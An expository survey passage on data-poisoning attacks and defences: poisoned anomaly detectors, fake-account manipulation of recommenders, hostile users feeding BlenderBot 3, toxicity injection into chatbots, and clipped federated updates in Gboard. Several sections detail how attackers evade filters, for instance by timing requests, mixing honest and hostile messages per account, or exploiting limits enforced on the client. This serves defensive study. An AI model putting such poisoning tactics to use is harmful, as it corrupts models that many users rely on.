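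In the first experiment, the attacker had full control of a detector that was trained on 250 requests and discarded the nearest old point. The attacker had to make roughly 5 to 88 replacements, or 2 to 35 per cent of the original number of points, to get an exploit accepted. The attack progressed about half as fast as the *i*/*n* formula predicts, partly because the attacker had to build each point from real sequences of bytes.

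They then calculated what share of the traffic each exploit would require against a detector trained on 1,000 requests. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, and the corresponding shares ran from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for the two extreme cases:

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
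| ALT-N WebAdmin (easiest) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (hardest) | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The theory predicted the threshold well in both cases, even though real requests might not satisfy the symmetry assumption. A false alarm threshold of 0.5 per cent was high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation.

The exponential bound would also have helped little against these 20 exploits, because long memory protects against distant targets and none of them was distant. Over 0.179 radii the logarithm is almost a straight line, so with 1,000 starting points the attacker needs about 196 points if the detector keeps everything and 179 if it forgets.

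Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5 to 20 per cent of the traffic would be very expensive on a highly visible site. It could be cheap on a smaller site such as the institute's, whose servers received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker there would need to add about 840 requests a day for the easiest exploit and 2,600 for the hardest, which one computer could send in minutes. The theorem assumes a value of *v* that an operator still has to enforce, for example by limiting how fast the detector learns from each source. An attacker could get round that limit by sending from many addresses.

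The limit also has to hold throughout the day. If the attacker's 840 requests arrive evenly mixed with honest traffic, they can shift the mean by about 0.058 radii on average. If they all arrive in a quiet hour with no honest requests in between, they fill most of a 1,000-point window and shift the mean by 0.84 radii, more than enough for any of the 20 exploits. A daily quota wouldn't prevent this, but shuffling a day's stored requests before the detector learns from them would restore the even mixture.

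### Why the theorem does not carry over to language models

Honest users protect the detector because every request they send pulls the same mean back towards normal. A language model learns many things at once, and honest users may supply no data on the one an attacker has chosen, such as how to respond to a rare phrase. The attacker's examples can then be a tiny share of all the data but most of the data on that behaviour, as with Cursor's suggestions in obscure kinds of file. The number of poisoned examples may therefore indicate the danger better than their share does, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found for models of very different sizes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

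The theorem also depends on the detector's simple geometry. The detector accepts or rejects a request based on its distance from the mean, and the radius limits in advance how far one accepted point can move that mean. In a language model, the effect of one conversation on the weights depends on their current values, and distance in weights is a poor measure of change in behaviour, as noted earlier.

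Kloft and Laskov also assume that the detector initially learns only from harmless requests, whereas a language model's original training data may already contain poisoned examples. They further assume that the average of honest data stays at the original mean. This is a problem even for the detector, which needs online learning because normal traffic changes. If honest traffic changes, it pulls the mean towards its new average, so the ceiling no longer limits how far the mean can move from its starting point. A chatbot's users ask about new events every week, so the original average would be a poor guide to what honest users want.

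In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) develop a more general way to prove such limits. They model an attacker who watches the system learn and chooses each poisoned point in response. In principle, their method applies to any rule that updates a system one data point at a time, but they show how to compute the limits only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, which sort data into two classes with a straight boundary. Like Kloft and Laskov, they assume that each point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker.

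One defence Bose and colleagues study is regularisation, which adds a constant pull towards a fixed reference point. This pull counteracts the attacker even when honest data don't, but it also limits learning from honest data. In their introductory example, a pull of strength σ makes the estimate settle at 1/(1 + σ) of the true mean, so σ = 0.25 leaves it 20 per cent below the true mean even with no attacker present. They propose choosing the strength by weighing that loss against the worst damage an attacker could do, and leave broader kinds of learning algorithm to future work.

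## Recommender systems that cap each user's influence

Kloft and Laskov's ceiling protects a detector only while the attacker supplies a small share of the data. Where registration is free, an attacker can raise that share by opening more accounts, and a limit on each account does not prevent this. Recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's ratings, have long had this problem because sellers profit when their products are recommended.

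Fake accounts can easily outvote honest users because few honest users rate any one item. Yu, Shi and colleagues put the share who do at perhaps 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent in *DSybil*. If an attacker controls 100,000 hijacked computers and runs just one account on each, a site would need 10 to 100 million honest users to match those votes.

Identity checks help, but asking for a passport or credit card scares users away, and text-message codes don't work well against an attacker with cheap phone accounts. Some defences use friendships between accounts, since inventing an account is easier than befriending a real person. Yu and colleagues calculate that these would also fall short. If each user has ten friends and the attacker takes over 0.1 per cent of honest accounts, the fake accounts let in through those friendships could be as numerous as the 1 per cent of honest users who vote. Attackers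 can also hire real people, who would pass any identity check. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites prices of about $0.80 to $3 for 100 of them.

### How the Influence Limiter works

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed giving a new account almost no influence and letting it earn more. They summarise the method in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. It works separately for each person who receives recommendations, here called Alice. When another user rates a film that Alice hasn't seen, the process is as follows:

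1. The software records its prediction for Alice just before and just after it takes the new rating into account.
2. Alice watches the film and rates it.
3. The software compares the two predictions with Alice's rating. If the new rating reduced the error, the rater gains that amount of credit. If it increased the error, the rater loses that amount.
4. When the same user rates another film, the software works out how much that rating could increase the error in the worst case. If this is more than the user's credit, the software scales the rating's effect down until it fits.

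Every account starts with credit of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage the operator will tolerate from them. An account can never do more harm than its past benefit plus *c*/*n*, so *n* accounts can do at most *c* of net damage, even if one person controls them all. Unlike Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, this limit doesn't depend on what share of the raters are honest.

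The method caps the size of each account's influence. The cap differs between accounts and changes with their record. A rater who only repeats what the software already predicts gains nothing, because the rating doesn't change the prediction.

### An example with seven accounts

Suppose the prediction is the probability that Alice will like a film, and the error is the squared distance from her verdict (1 if she likes it, 0 if she doesn't). The prediction for each film starts at 0.5, so the initial error is 0.25 whether or not she likes it. The operator chooses *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, which gives each new account a credit of 0.01.

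An honest rater likes a film and would move the prediction for Alice from 0.5 to 0.9. If Alice disliked the film, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase of 0.56. The rater has credit for an increase of only 0.01, so the software moves the prediction to 0.51. Alice likes the film, the error falls by almost 0.01, and the rater's credit nearly doubles. If the rater is right about six more films, the credit rises to 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.25, 0.41 and 0.63. The credit is then more than 0.56, so the rater can move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9.

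An attacker rates five films honestly, which brings one account's credit to 0.25. The attacker then uses that account and five new ones to promote a bad film, and the honest rater responds:

| Who rates the bad film | Credit before | Prediction | Credit after Alice dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five new fake accounts | 0.01 each | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0 |
| Attacker's older account | 0.25 | 0.55 → 0.74 | 0 |
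| Honest rater | 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.17 | 1.15 |

The attacker's six accounts added about 0.30 to the error on this film, but the older account had already removed 0.24 from the error on earlier films. The net damage is 0.06, or 0.01 per account. With no credit left, these accounts can't change another prediction, so they can't earn more credit.

If the honest rater had not responded, the prediction would have stayed at 0.74. The guarantee limits total damage over all films but does little to limit the damage to any one film. With these settings, 75 new accounts could push a single prediction from 0.5 to 1. With *c* = 0.1, all 100 accounts together could push it no higher than 0.59, but honest newcomers would also start with a tenth of the credit.

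The guarantee also applies to each recipient separately. Accounts that have misled Alice can start afresh with Bob, so the total permitted damage grows with the number of recipients. Resnick and Sami leave the safe use of evidence from several recipients to future work.

### What honest raters lose

In the example, the honest rater could have removed 0.24 from the error on each of the first seven films, or 1.68 in all, but the limits reduced this total to 0.62. If the operator had prepared for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the honest rater would have needed 14 correct ratings instead of seven to gain full influence. The number of correct ratings needed grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c* because credit roughly doubles with each early success.

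In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), Resnick and Sami proved that the same relationship holds in general. The Influence Limiter discards some information from each honest rater, which adds error of at most the order of log(*n*/*c*) over everything that person rates. They proved that any equally robust recommender must discard about as much in the worst case. Their proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. It takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a guesser, so a system that limits guessers' influence must also limit the influence of informed newcomers.

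The same proof shows that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because one that did would have to discard everything honest raters contribute. Even a finite limit puts people who rate only a few things at a heavy disadvantage, since they may leave before they have earned any real influence.

### Van Roy and Yan: the recipient's own ratings as protection

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied a defence that keeps no score for individual raters. It relies on Alice's own ratings to show which data describe her taste. If *r* is the manipulated fraction of the data and *n* is now the number of products Alice has rated, then

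$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The bound applies to algorithms that Van Roy and Yan call linear. The probability such an algorithm gives to any whole set of ratings is (1 − *r*) times the probability it would have learned from honest data alone, plus *r* times the probability it would have learned from manipulated data alone. The combined probability is therefore at least (1 − *r*) times the honest one. Distortion here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the honest probability to the combined one, so the total distortion can't exceed ln(1/(1 − *r*)) however many products Alice rates. Dividing this limit by *n* gives the limit on average distortion per product.

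For *r* = 10 per cent and *n* = 20, the bound on distortion is 0.105/20, or about 0.005. The loss of accuracy in like-or-dislike predictions can be larger than this, but it is at most the square root of half the distortion, or about 0.05. A system that would have been right 80 per cent of the time is then right at least about 75 per cent of the time, averaged over those 20 products.

The expression 1/(1 − *r*) is the total number of accounts per honest account, so the number of products Alice must rate again grows logarithmically with that ratio. If 99 per cent of the data were fake, she would need to rate about 920 products to get the protection that about 21 give her when 10 per cent are fake.

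An average is less reassuring when an attacker wants to promote one product, because the whole 0.105 could fall on that product. The bound would then allow its predicted rating to shift by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation also assumes that Alice's ratings follow the pattern the algorithm learned from honest data, so the guarantee is weaker for someone with unusual tastes.

Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which Amazon, Netflix and YouTube used at the time, don't have this protection. They predict Alice's ratings from the users whose histories most resemble hers. Van Roy and Yan constructed a case in which attackers copy every honest profile and add false ratings for products the honest user hasn't rated. The copies match Alice as well as the originals do, so they stay among her neighbours. With half the data manipulated, the typical error stays at 0.24 however many products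 she rates. Van Roy and Yan also added fake profiles to real Netflix ratings from 4,000 users. Distortion stayed below the theoretical bound with the two algorithms of the kind they recommend, but far exceeded it with a nearest-neighbour algorithm.

### DSybil and the few people who vote a lot

Yu and colleagues say that DSybil can defend against an unlimited number of fake accounts over time. This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's result, because DSybil still needs a limit, *M*, on how many of those accounts vote on any one item.

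DSybil deals with items that are either good or bad, such as news stories or downloads that may be corrupted, and counts only votes in favour. Each account starts with no trust from Alice, the user receiving recommendations. DSybil recommends an item whose voters' combined trust reaches a threshold, or a random item if none qualifies. When a randomly chosen item turns out to be good, its voters who had no trust share a small fixed amount, and DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When any recommended item turns out to be bad, DSybil halves its voters' trust.

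Newly trusted fakes can't bias the random choice. If DSybil instead chose the item with the most trust even when that trust was below the threshold, attackers could cause a number of bad recommendations proportional to *M*. With the random choice, the expected number is at most proportional to *D* log *M*, where *D* is the smallest number of honest people with Alice's taste who have together voted for a large fraction of the good items. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

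Suppose half of all items are good, five people who share a user's tastes cover 60 per cent of the good ones, and 10 billion fake accounts vote on each item. The user can then expect at most about 1,200 bad recommendations over their whole time on the system, by Yu and colleagues' formula. Doubling the number of fake accounts adds only about 33. Adding honest users helps just as slowly. It helps much more if honest users stay longer and vote more, because fewer of them are then needed to cover the good items.

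The guarantee therefore depends on a few prolific voters who share Alice's taste. Yu and colleagues looked for such voters in a year of votes from Digg, a site where readers voted for news stories. The data didn't show who shared whose taste, so they chose the like-minded users at random. Even if only one user in a hundred shared Alice's taste, fewer than five people could cover 60 per cent of the stories, and removing the 100 heaviest voters hardly changed this. But people with a real minority taste might vote less often, or on fewer of the stories that Alice would like.

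In tests on the Digg data, about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad when each story had up to 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to about 4 per cent if Alice had used DSybil for a month before the attack. To limit *M*, Yu and colleagues would make each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once any item had an extremely large number of votes. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes on one item.

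### Accounts that behave well until it pays not to

A simple trial period gives little protection. If a site trusts an account after ten good votes, an attacker can vote for ten items that are already popular, which helps nobody, and then start cheating. The Influence Limiter gives such votes almost no credit because they barely change the prediction. DSybil gives them none once an item has enough trusted support. Yu and colleagues show that without DSybil's rule, all *M* fake accounts could build up full trust by voting for good items, and each could then cause a bad recommendation.

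An attacker must therefore help Alice first, but the help may be only with low-stakes predictions. The Influence Limiter treats an error about a comedy the same as an error about a fraudulent investment. An account could earn credit by rating many comedies accurately, then use it to promote one fraudulent investment. Alice could lose her savings even though her predictions were hardly worse overall. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping separate credit for high-stakes items, but honest raters would have to earn their influence again for each kind of item.

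Another weakness is that the Influence Limiter scores only the immediate effect of a rating. A fake rating can also change how the software processes later ratings, so that an honest rater's next contribution moves the prediction the wrong way and the honest rater loses the credit. Resnick and Sami had not solved this problem. They consider the threat more acute in recommenders than in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because recommenders typically use well-known algorithms and an attacker can predict their response.

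### When there is no later truth

Both the Influence Limiter and DSybil wait for Alice's own verdict on an item before they adjust other accounts' credit. An attacker can't easily fake that verdict, but Alice may never give one. If an attacker gives a good film low ratings, Alice may not watch it, and the attacker's account loses no credit. DSybil avoids this attack by ignoring negative votes.

Alice often couldn't give a reliable verdict anyway. She can tell whether she enjoyed a film, but perhaps not whether a chatbot's answer about a medicine was correct. If an operator treats other people's votes as the truth instead, fake accounts can cast those votes too. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) shows that weaker evidence can be enough for protection in some settings. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious user in a game where players do each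 other favours but can barely tell when they have received one.

A click on a "Not Interested" button cannot be checked against later evidence, since nobody can prove that the user was interested. De Toni and colleagues studied a recommender that bases a safety guarantee on these clicks, a design that several of them had proposed in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). The operator chooses α, the largest average share of unwanted items that a feed may contain. The software estimates how likely each user is to flag each item and removes items above a risk threshold. It sets one threshold for everybody, using a sample of users' past flags.

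Suppose *K* of the *Q* users in the sample work together and flag a fraction *ρ* of what they see. De Toni and colleagues prove that the expected share of unwanted items for everyone else is then at most

$$\max\left(0,\; \alpha - \frac{K}{Q+1}\,\rho\right).$$

The group uses up part of the permitted total, so the software filters everyone's feed more strictly. The guarantee about unwanted items still holds, but the recommendations get worse.

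De Toni and colleagues simulated this with data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. About 40 users, or 1 per cent of the sample, could reduce a standard measure of ranking quality for other users by up to 20 per cent while flagging no more than 1 per cent of what they saw. When they flagged 10 per cent, up to 80 per cent of the recommendations to other users were videos those users had already seen, because the software fills gaps with old videos that nobody flagged. So few people can have this effect because honest users flag only about 0.002 per cent of videos on average. If 1 per cent of users flag a tenth of what they see, they raise the average flagging rate to about fifty times that.

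These are worst cases, because the strongest attack targets videos with the lowest estimated risk, and ordinary users can't see those estimates. When 0.2 per cent of users each flagged a tenth of their videos, this attack reduced ranking quality by about 10 per cent, but flagging the most-liked videos reduced it by only about 2 per cent. The group also couldn't suppress a chosen category, because the threshold depends on how many items people flag, not on the items' categories.

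As a remedy, De Toni and colleagues tested giving each user a separate threshold based only on that user's flags, so the group could spoil only its own members' feeds. Under the strongest attack, other users saw about 99 per cent fewer repeated videos than with the shared threshold. This method doesn't require finding out the correct answer later or estimating how many accounts are fake, but it has very little data on people who rarely flag anything. De Toni and colleagues suggest that new users could start with the threshold of people they are connected to, but this would give fake accounts among those connections some influence again.

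## BlenderBot 3: filtering by user instead of by message

A recommender can give each user a separate threshold, but a chatbot developer usually wants one model that improves for everybody, so it has to decide whose contributions the model should learn from. Meta worked on this problem with BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022.

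People talked to the bot on a public website, after agreeing not to provoke offensive replies on purpose. They could give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "rude". They could also keep a conversation out of the research data by unticking a box. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the plan continual learning, but explains in a footnote that Meta would train the model in large successive batches and not update it online.

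*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported within days of the launch that the bot repeated stereotypes about Jewish people and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Because of the delay, Meta had not yet retrained the bot on any users' conversations, so users couldn't have caused these first bad headlines by changing the model's weights. The bot did keep notes about the person it was talking to, so a user could still influence it within a conversation.

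A separate safety classifier checked each user message and each reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a launch post updated on 9 August, users who gave feedback flagged about 290 of 260,000 replies (0.11 per cent) as inappropriate.

### What people sent to the bot

Meta paid online crowdworkers to judge some of the messages. They rated 31 per cent of the human messages in this sample as poor. They rated 42 per cent of the poor messages, or about 13 per cent of the human messages in the sample, as rude or inappropriate. Most of the other poor messages were off topic, nonsensical or unresponsive to what the bot had said.

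*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. It classes a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, and about 26 per cent met this test. A small trial before the launch, with users recruited through an advertisement, had drawn far less hostility. Like Microsoft's user studies for Tay, the trial poorly predicted how people would behave once the bot was in the news.

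Users' votes were more reliable than their messages. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated only 45.5 per cent of the users' messages as good, but agreed with 81 per cent of their thumbs up. But the crowdworkers also liked 77 per cent of the replies without a vote in those conversations, so a thumbs up added little information. Sincere votes could be wrong too. Crowdworkers approved of about half the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. A filter that removes everyone who disagrees with the majority would therefore remove many honest people.

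### The SafetyMix test

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of filtering. Each simulated user supplies about ten messages, labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a classifier learns from them to recognise unsafe text. The messages came from an earlier collection in which 10 per cent were unsafe. Each run used 200 messages for training and 24 for deciding when to stop training (validation). The researchers kept the sets small because the task would otherwise have been too easy.

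To find suspect messages, the software splits the training data into parts. It trains a screening model on all but one part, predicts the labels in the remaining part, and repeats this until it has checked every message. It can then remove messages in three ways:

- Message removal discards each message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
- User removal discards everything from a user whose labels disagree too often.
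- Combined removal discards the worst users, then the suspect messages from everyone else.

In the hostile settings, half the users were helpful and the other half were all of one hostile type. Each error rate below is the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have an error rate of 50 per cent.

| The other half of the users | No filter | Message removal | User removal | Combined removal |
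|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also helpful | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Ordinary hostile users, who reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| The same, with text that is hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Send only unsafe, hard-to-judge text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

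The combined filter cut the error from 31 to 12 per cent when ordinary hostile users were present. A perfect filter would have cut it to 8 per cent, which is still above the 4 per cent reached with helpful users only, because removing the bad data leaves less to learn from. When all users were helpful, the combined filter raised the error from 4 to 5 per cent because it discarded some honest messages.

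Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best holds only for methods that also look at single messages. User removal alone never did better than message removal. Ordinary hostile users labelled one message in five correctly, and removing those users discarded their correct labels, which matters when there are only 200 messages.

Ju and colleagues also tested a softer method, which gives each message the score

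$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g.$$

Here *f* is the probability that the screening model assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over that user's other messages, and α sets how much weight each gets. Suppose α is 0.5 and the software removes messages that score below 0.5. A message with *f* = 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, so it stays. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.4 and the software removes it. This method reduced the error with ordinary hostile users to 15 per cent and did no harm when everyone was helpful.

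### Why one kind of user defeated the filters

Every removal method increased the error when hostile users sent only unsafe text and marked it safe. The combined filter raised it from 21 to 28 per cent.

The screening model learns from the same labels it is meant to check. In a training set of 200 messages, the hostile users supply about 100 unsafe messages marked safe. If a tenth of the helpful users' messages are unsafe, the helpful users supply only about ten unsafe messages that are correctly marked. Most of the unsafe messages in the training set are therefore marked safe, so the screening model learns to mark unsafe text as safe. Message removal caught only 12 per cent of the hostile users' messages, and 71 per cent of the messages it removed were honest.

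Combined removal was better at detection. For every 100 hostile messages, it caught 63 and also removed about 30 honest ones. This lowered the hostile share of the training set from a half to about 35 per cent, but the classifier still got worse. The honest messages it removed may have included most of the few correct examples of unsafe text. Ju and colleagues tentatively suggest that the imbalance between the labels and the lack of any correctly labelled examples of such hard-to-judge text contributed to the problem.

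This can't be the whole explanation, because user removal took out only hostile messages in this setting and still produced the highest error, 38 per cent. Chance may have played a part. The 24 validation messages would have included only one or two marked unsafe, and that set was filtered as well, so the software had little evidence for deciding when to stop training.

The screen in Kongsilp's shopping assistant didn't have this weakness because it stayed fixed while the assistant learned. The standards for a fixed screen must come from data that users can't influence, such as labels from paid and checked workers.

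### The check on real conversations

Ju and colleagues then tested how well their methods detect poor responses, using 527 user messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response. The soft method, which considers the user's other messages, identified poor responses more accurately than scoring each message alone.

This supports the view that people who send one bad message tend to send more. It is weaker evidence about learning, because Ju and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the filtered messages or include combined removal in this comparison. They also used an existing safety classifier as the screen. Its standards did not come from BlenderBot's users, so the check avoided the problem that made the filters fail in SafetyMix.

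### BlenderBot 3x, the successor

Xu and colleagues used the collected conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained a reward model, in this case a classifier that predicts whether people would rate a reply as good. Trained on about 94,000 votes from the public, it was right 80.7 per cent of the time. After they removed the votes of users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0 per cent. With about 23,000 labels from crowdworkers instead, it reached 88.8 per cent, and with both sources 89.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also labelled the test examples. Even so, filtering the public's votes helped much less than paying for a smaller set of labels.

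When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of the bot to imitate all the human messages, its replies got worse. They had more success training on the bot's own past replies, making those the reward model classified as good more likely and those it classified as bad less likely. For the full-sized model, they also left out good replies from conversations in which the user had sent something unsafe. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4 per cent of its replies as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. That comparison used only conversations that had been safe up to that point.

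Hostile conversations needed separate training. In the smaller version, learning from the reward model's labels raised the share of replies that the reward model scored as good from 83.3 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. The update would have passed an evaluation gate that measured only general quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model measured many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled good were unsafe.

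They then tried training the bot on what to say to a hostile user. A bot trained to change the subject with a single stock reply gave safe replies 99.4 per cent of the time in the most hostile conversations, but it used that reply so often elsewhere that its quality score fell to 39.7 per cent. Varying the wording and adding examples of when not to change the subject brought the score back to 90.4 per cent, with 99.6 per cent of replies safe. The safety figures may be too high, because the same classifier had picked out the unsafe replies for training and measured the safety of the results.

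Meta released about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback, with identifying details removed, along with crowdworkers' judgements of about 23,000 messages. Other researchers can use the data to study hostile users, but anyone who trains a chatbot on it has to do their own filtering. If someone later finds a poisoned message, Meta can't remove it from models that others have already trained.

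### Replacing bad replies instead of deleting them

Attackers can also write messages to get past a filter. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to feed abuse to bots that learn periodically by imitating their users (*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*). They found that attackers who adapted their wording could considerably weaken the existing filters.

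Several of the same researchers later built a defence that assumes the filter will miss some toxic replies. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to find toxic replies in the training data and replaces each one with a harmless reply to the same message. It trains the chatbot on the repaired data, then applies preference tuning to make each harmless reply more likely than the toxic one it replaced.

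In one experiment, researchers trained a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA-2 model on 40,000 examples, 12,000 of them offensive. The table shows how often it gave a toxic reply to a toxic message, using two different classifiers and a stock harmless reply. The rate was 8.8 per cent without poisoning and 50.8 per cent with poisoning and no defence.

| Treatment of flagged examples | LLaMA-2 as classifier | OpenAI's moderation service as classifier |
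|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 28.2% | 38% |
| Replace the reply | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| Replace the reply, then preference tuning | 0.2% | 2.8% |

Deleting a toxic example stops the chatbot from learning from it but doesn't teach the chatbot how to answer a hostile message. Replacing the toxic reply with a safe one teaches that, and can outweigh similar toxic examples that the classifier missed. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since penalising unsafe replies hardly improved BlenderBot's safety until they also trained it on safe ones.

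Cheruvu and colleagues also tested a small chatbot retrained on conversations with users, some of them attackers trying to evade the filter. The rate of toxic replies to toxic messages fell from 54.8 per cent to 18.1 per cent with an earlier filter, and to 0.6 per cent with Optimus.

Optimus's developers overstate its robustness when they say it can tolerate extreme bias in its classifier. In one experiment, they made the classifier miss 85 per cent of replies that agreed with a toxic message, which were the most common kind, and 46 per cent of the chatbot's replies were still toxic. Optimus also works only on harm that a toxicity classifier can recognise at least some of the time. A politely worded lie about a medicine would probably not be flagged, so Optimus would not replace it.

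Preference tuning penalises the chatbot for moving away from a reference model, and this penalty resembles a soft cap on total drift. But the reference in Optimus is the chatbot after its first round of training, so it may already have learned from poisoned examples that the classifier missed. Cheruvu and colleagues found that weakening the penalty made the chatbot less toxic. The penalty limits how far preference tuning can repair the chatbot, but it doesn't limit the harm that poisoned data can do.

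### What an attacker can still get through

Suppose a screen catches half of all hostile messages and never flags an honest one. If an account sends ten hostile messages, removing the flagged ones still lets about five through. Now suppose the operator also discards every account with more than three of its ten messages flagged. An account that sends only hostile messages then gets an average of 1.3 through, because the operator usually discards all ten. An attacker who knows the rule can raise that average to about 2.4 by sending six hostile messages and four honest ones.

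Filtering by user therefore halves the number of hostile messages that a careful attacker gets into the training set with each account, and blocks more of a careless attacker's messages. Like the schemes that make accounts earn their influence, it forces attackers to contribute something useful. But 100 careful accounts still get about 240 hostile messages into the training set. An attacker could also use a new account for every message, so that the filter has no other messages from that account to use. A model that updates during a conversation has the same problem with honest newcomers, because it must accept or reject their messages before there is much evidence of their behaviour.

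The screen doesn't limit how much those 240 messages can affect the model, and on a rare subject they might be nearly all the training data. The damage could also build up if the operator trains the next screen on data that the last one passed. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of learning. Capping each account's influence on the model would limit the harm even from messages the screen wrongly accepts, although an attacker could still add more accounts.

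## Google's keyboard: clipped updates and limits on how often a phone takes part

The word-prediction models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, learn from what people type. Google's staff can't read that typing, so they can't filter it the way Meta could filter BlenderBot's training messages, which it had copies of. Google instead limits how far and how often each phone can change a model.

In federated learning, each phone keeps its data, trains a shared model on it, and sends only the resulting weight changes to a server. The server combines the changes from many phones into a new version of the model. Google introduced the method in 2017, according to *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022).

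The Gboard models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank candidates for the word a user is typing. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who might want the model to suggest a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Google trains separate models for different languages and regions, so a poisoned model would affect only its own users, though there can be millions of them.

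### One round of training

Google trains each model in hundreds or thousands of rounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe what happens in each one:

1. The server selects at least 6,500 phones that are charging, have an unmetered internet connection and have finished their waiting time. Each phone downloads the current model.
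2. Each phone trains the model on its own text. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is the phone's update, *u*.
3. If the update is longer than a set length *C*, the phone shortens it.
4. The server adds the updates together, adds random noise and divides the total by the number of phones. It uses the result to adjust the model.
5. Each phone waits before it may take part again. For the 2023 models, the wait was between two and six days.

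The shortening, or clipping, follows the formula

$$u_{\text{clipped}} = u \times \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\right),$$

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of the update. Google settled on *C* = 5 for its British English model. An update of length 20 then shrinks to a quarter of its size but keeps its direction, and an update of length 3 stays as it is. With 6,500 phones in a round, a phone that follows the rules can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. Without clipping, an attacker could multiply an update by 6,500. Late in training, when honest updates are small, that would replace the whole model with the attacker's version in a single round.

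The cap affects honest users too. Xu and colleagues set it near the median length of the updates, so it shortens about half of them. They also tried adjusting *C* during training, but the German model then made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 7 × *C*. Even if an attacker put the whole permitted length of an update into one weight, the noise would typically be several times larger than that change. However, the training algorithm coordinates the noise between rounds so that much of it later cancels out, while an attacker's repeated updates in one direction add up. The waiting time limits how often one phone can send them.

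Google measures the effect of making phones wait before taking part again by the smallest number of rounds between two appearances of the same phone. The smaller this gap, the more noise the server must add to give the same privacy, as *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) explains. For the Spanish model used in Spain, a one-day wait produced a gap of 313 rounds, and a six-day wait raised it to 526. Google estimated that 4.21 million phones were available, and each round used 6,500, so the gap could not have exceeded about 650. Portugal had only about 830,000 available phones, so some took part up to eight times in 530 rounds.

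A training run also ends after a limited number of rounds, and Google starts new models from one trained on public web pages. An attacker's influence therefore doesn't necessarily accumulate from one model to the next, as it can when a system never stops learning.

### Which limits the phone enforces

Attackers control their own phones, so a limit that runs on the phone is weaker than one that runs on the server. In the system Google described in 2023, the server adds the noise, but each phone clips its own update and keeps the timer that limits how often it takes part. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published, the server does not check the size of the update again.

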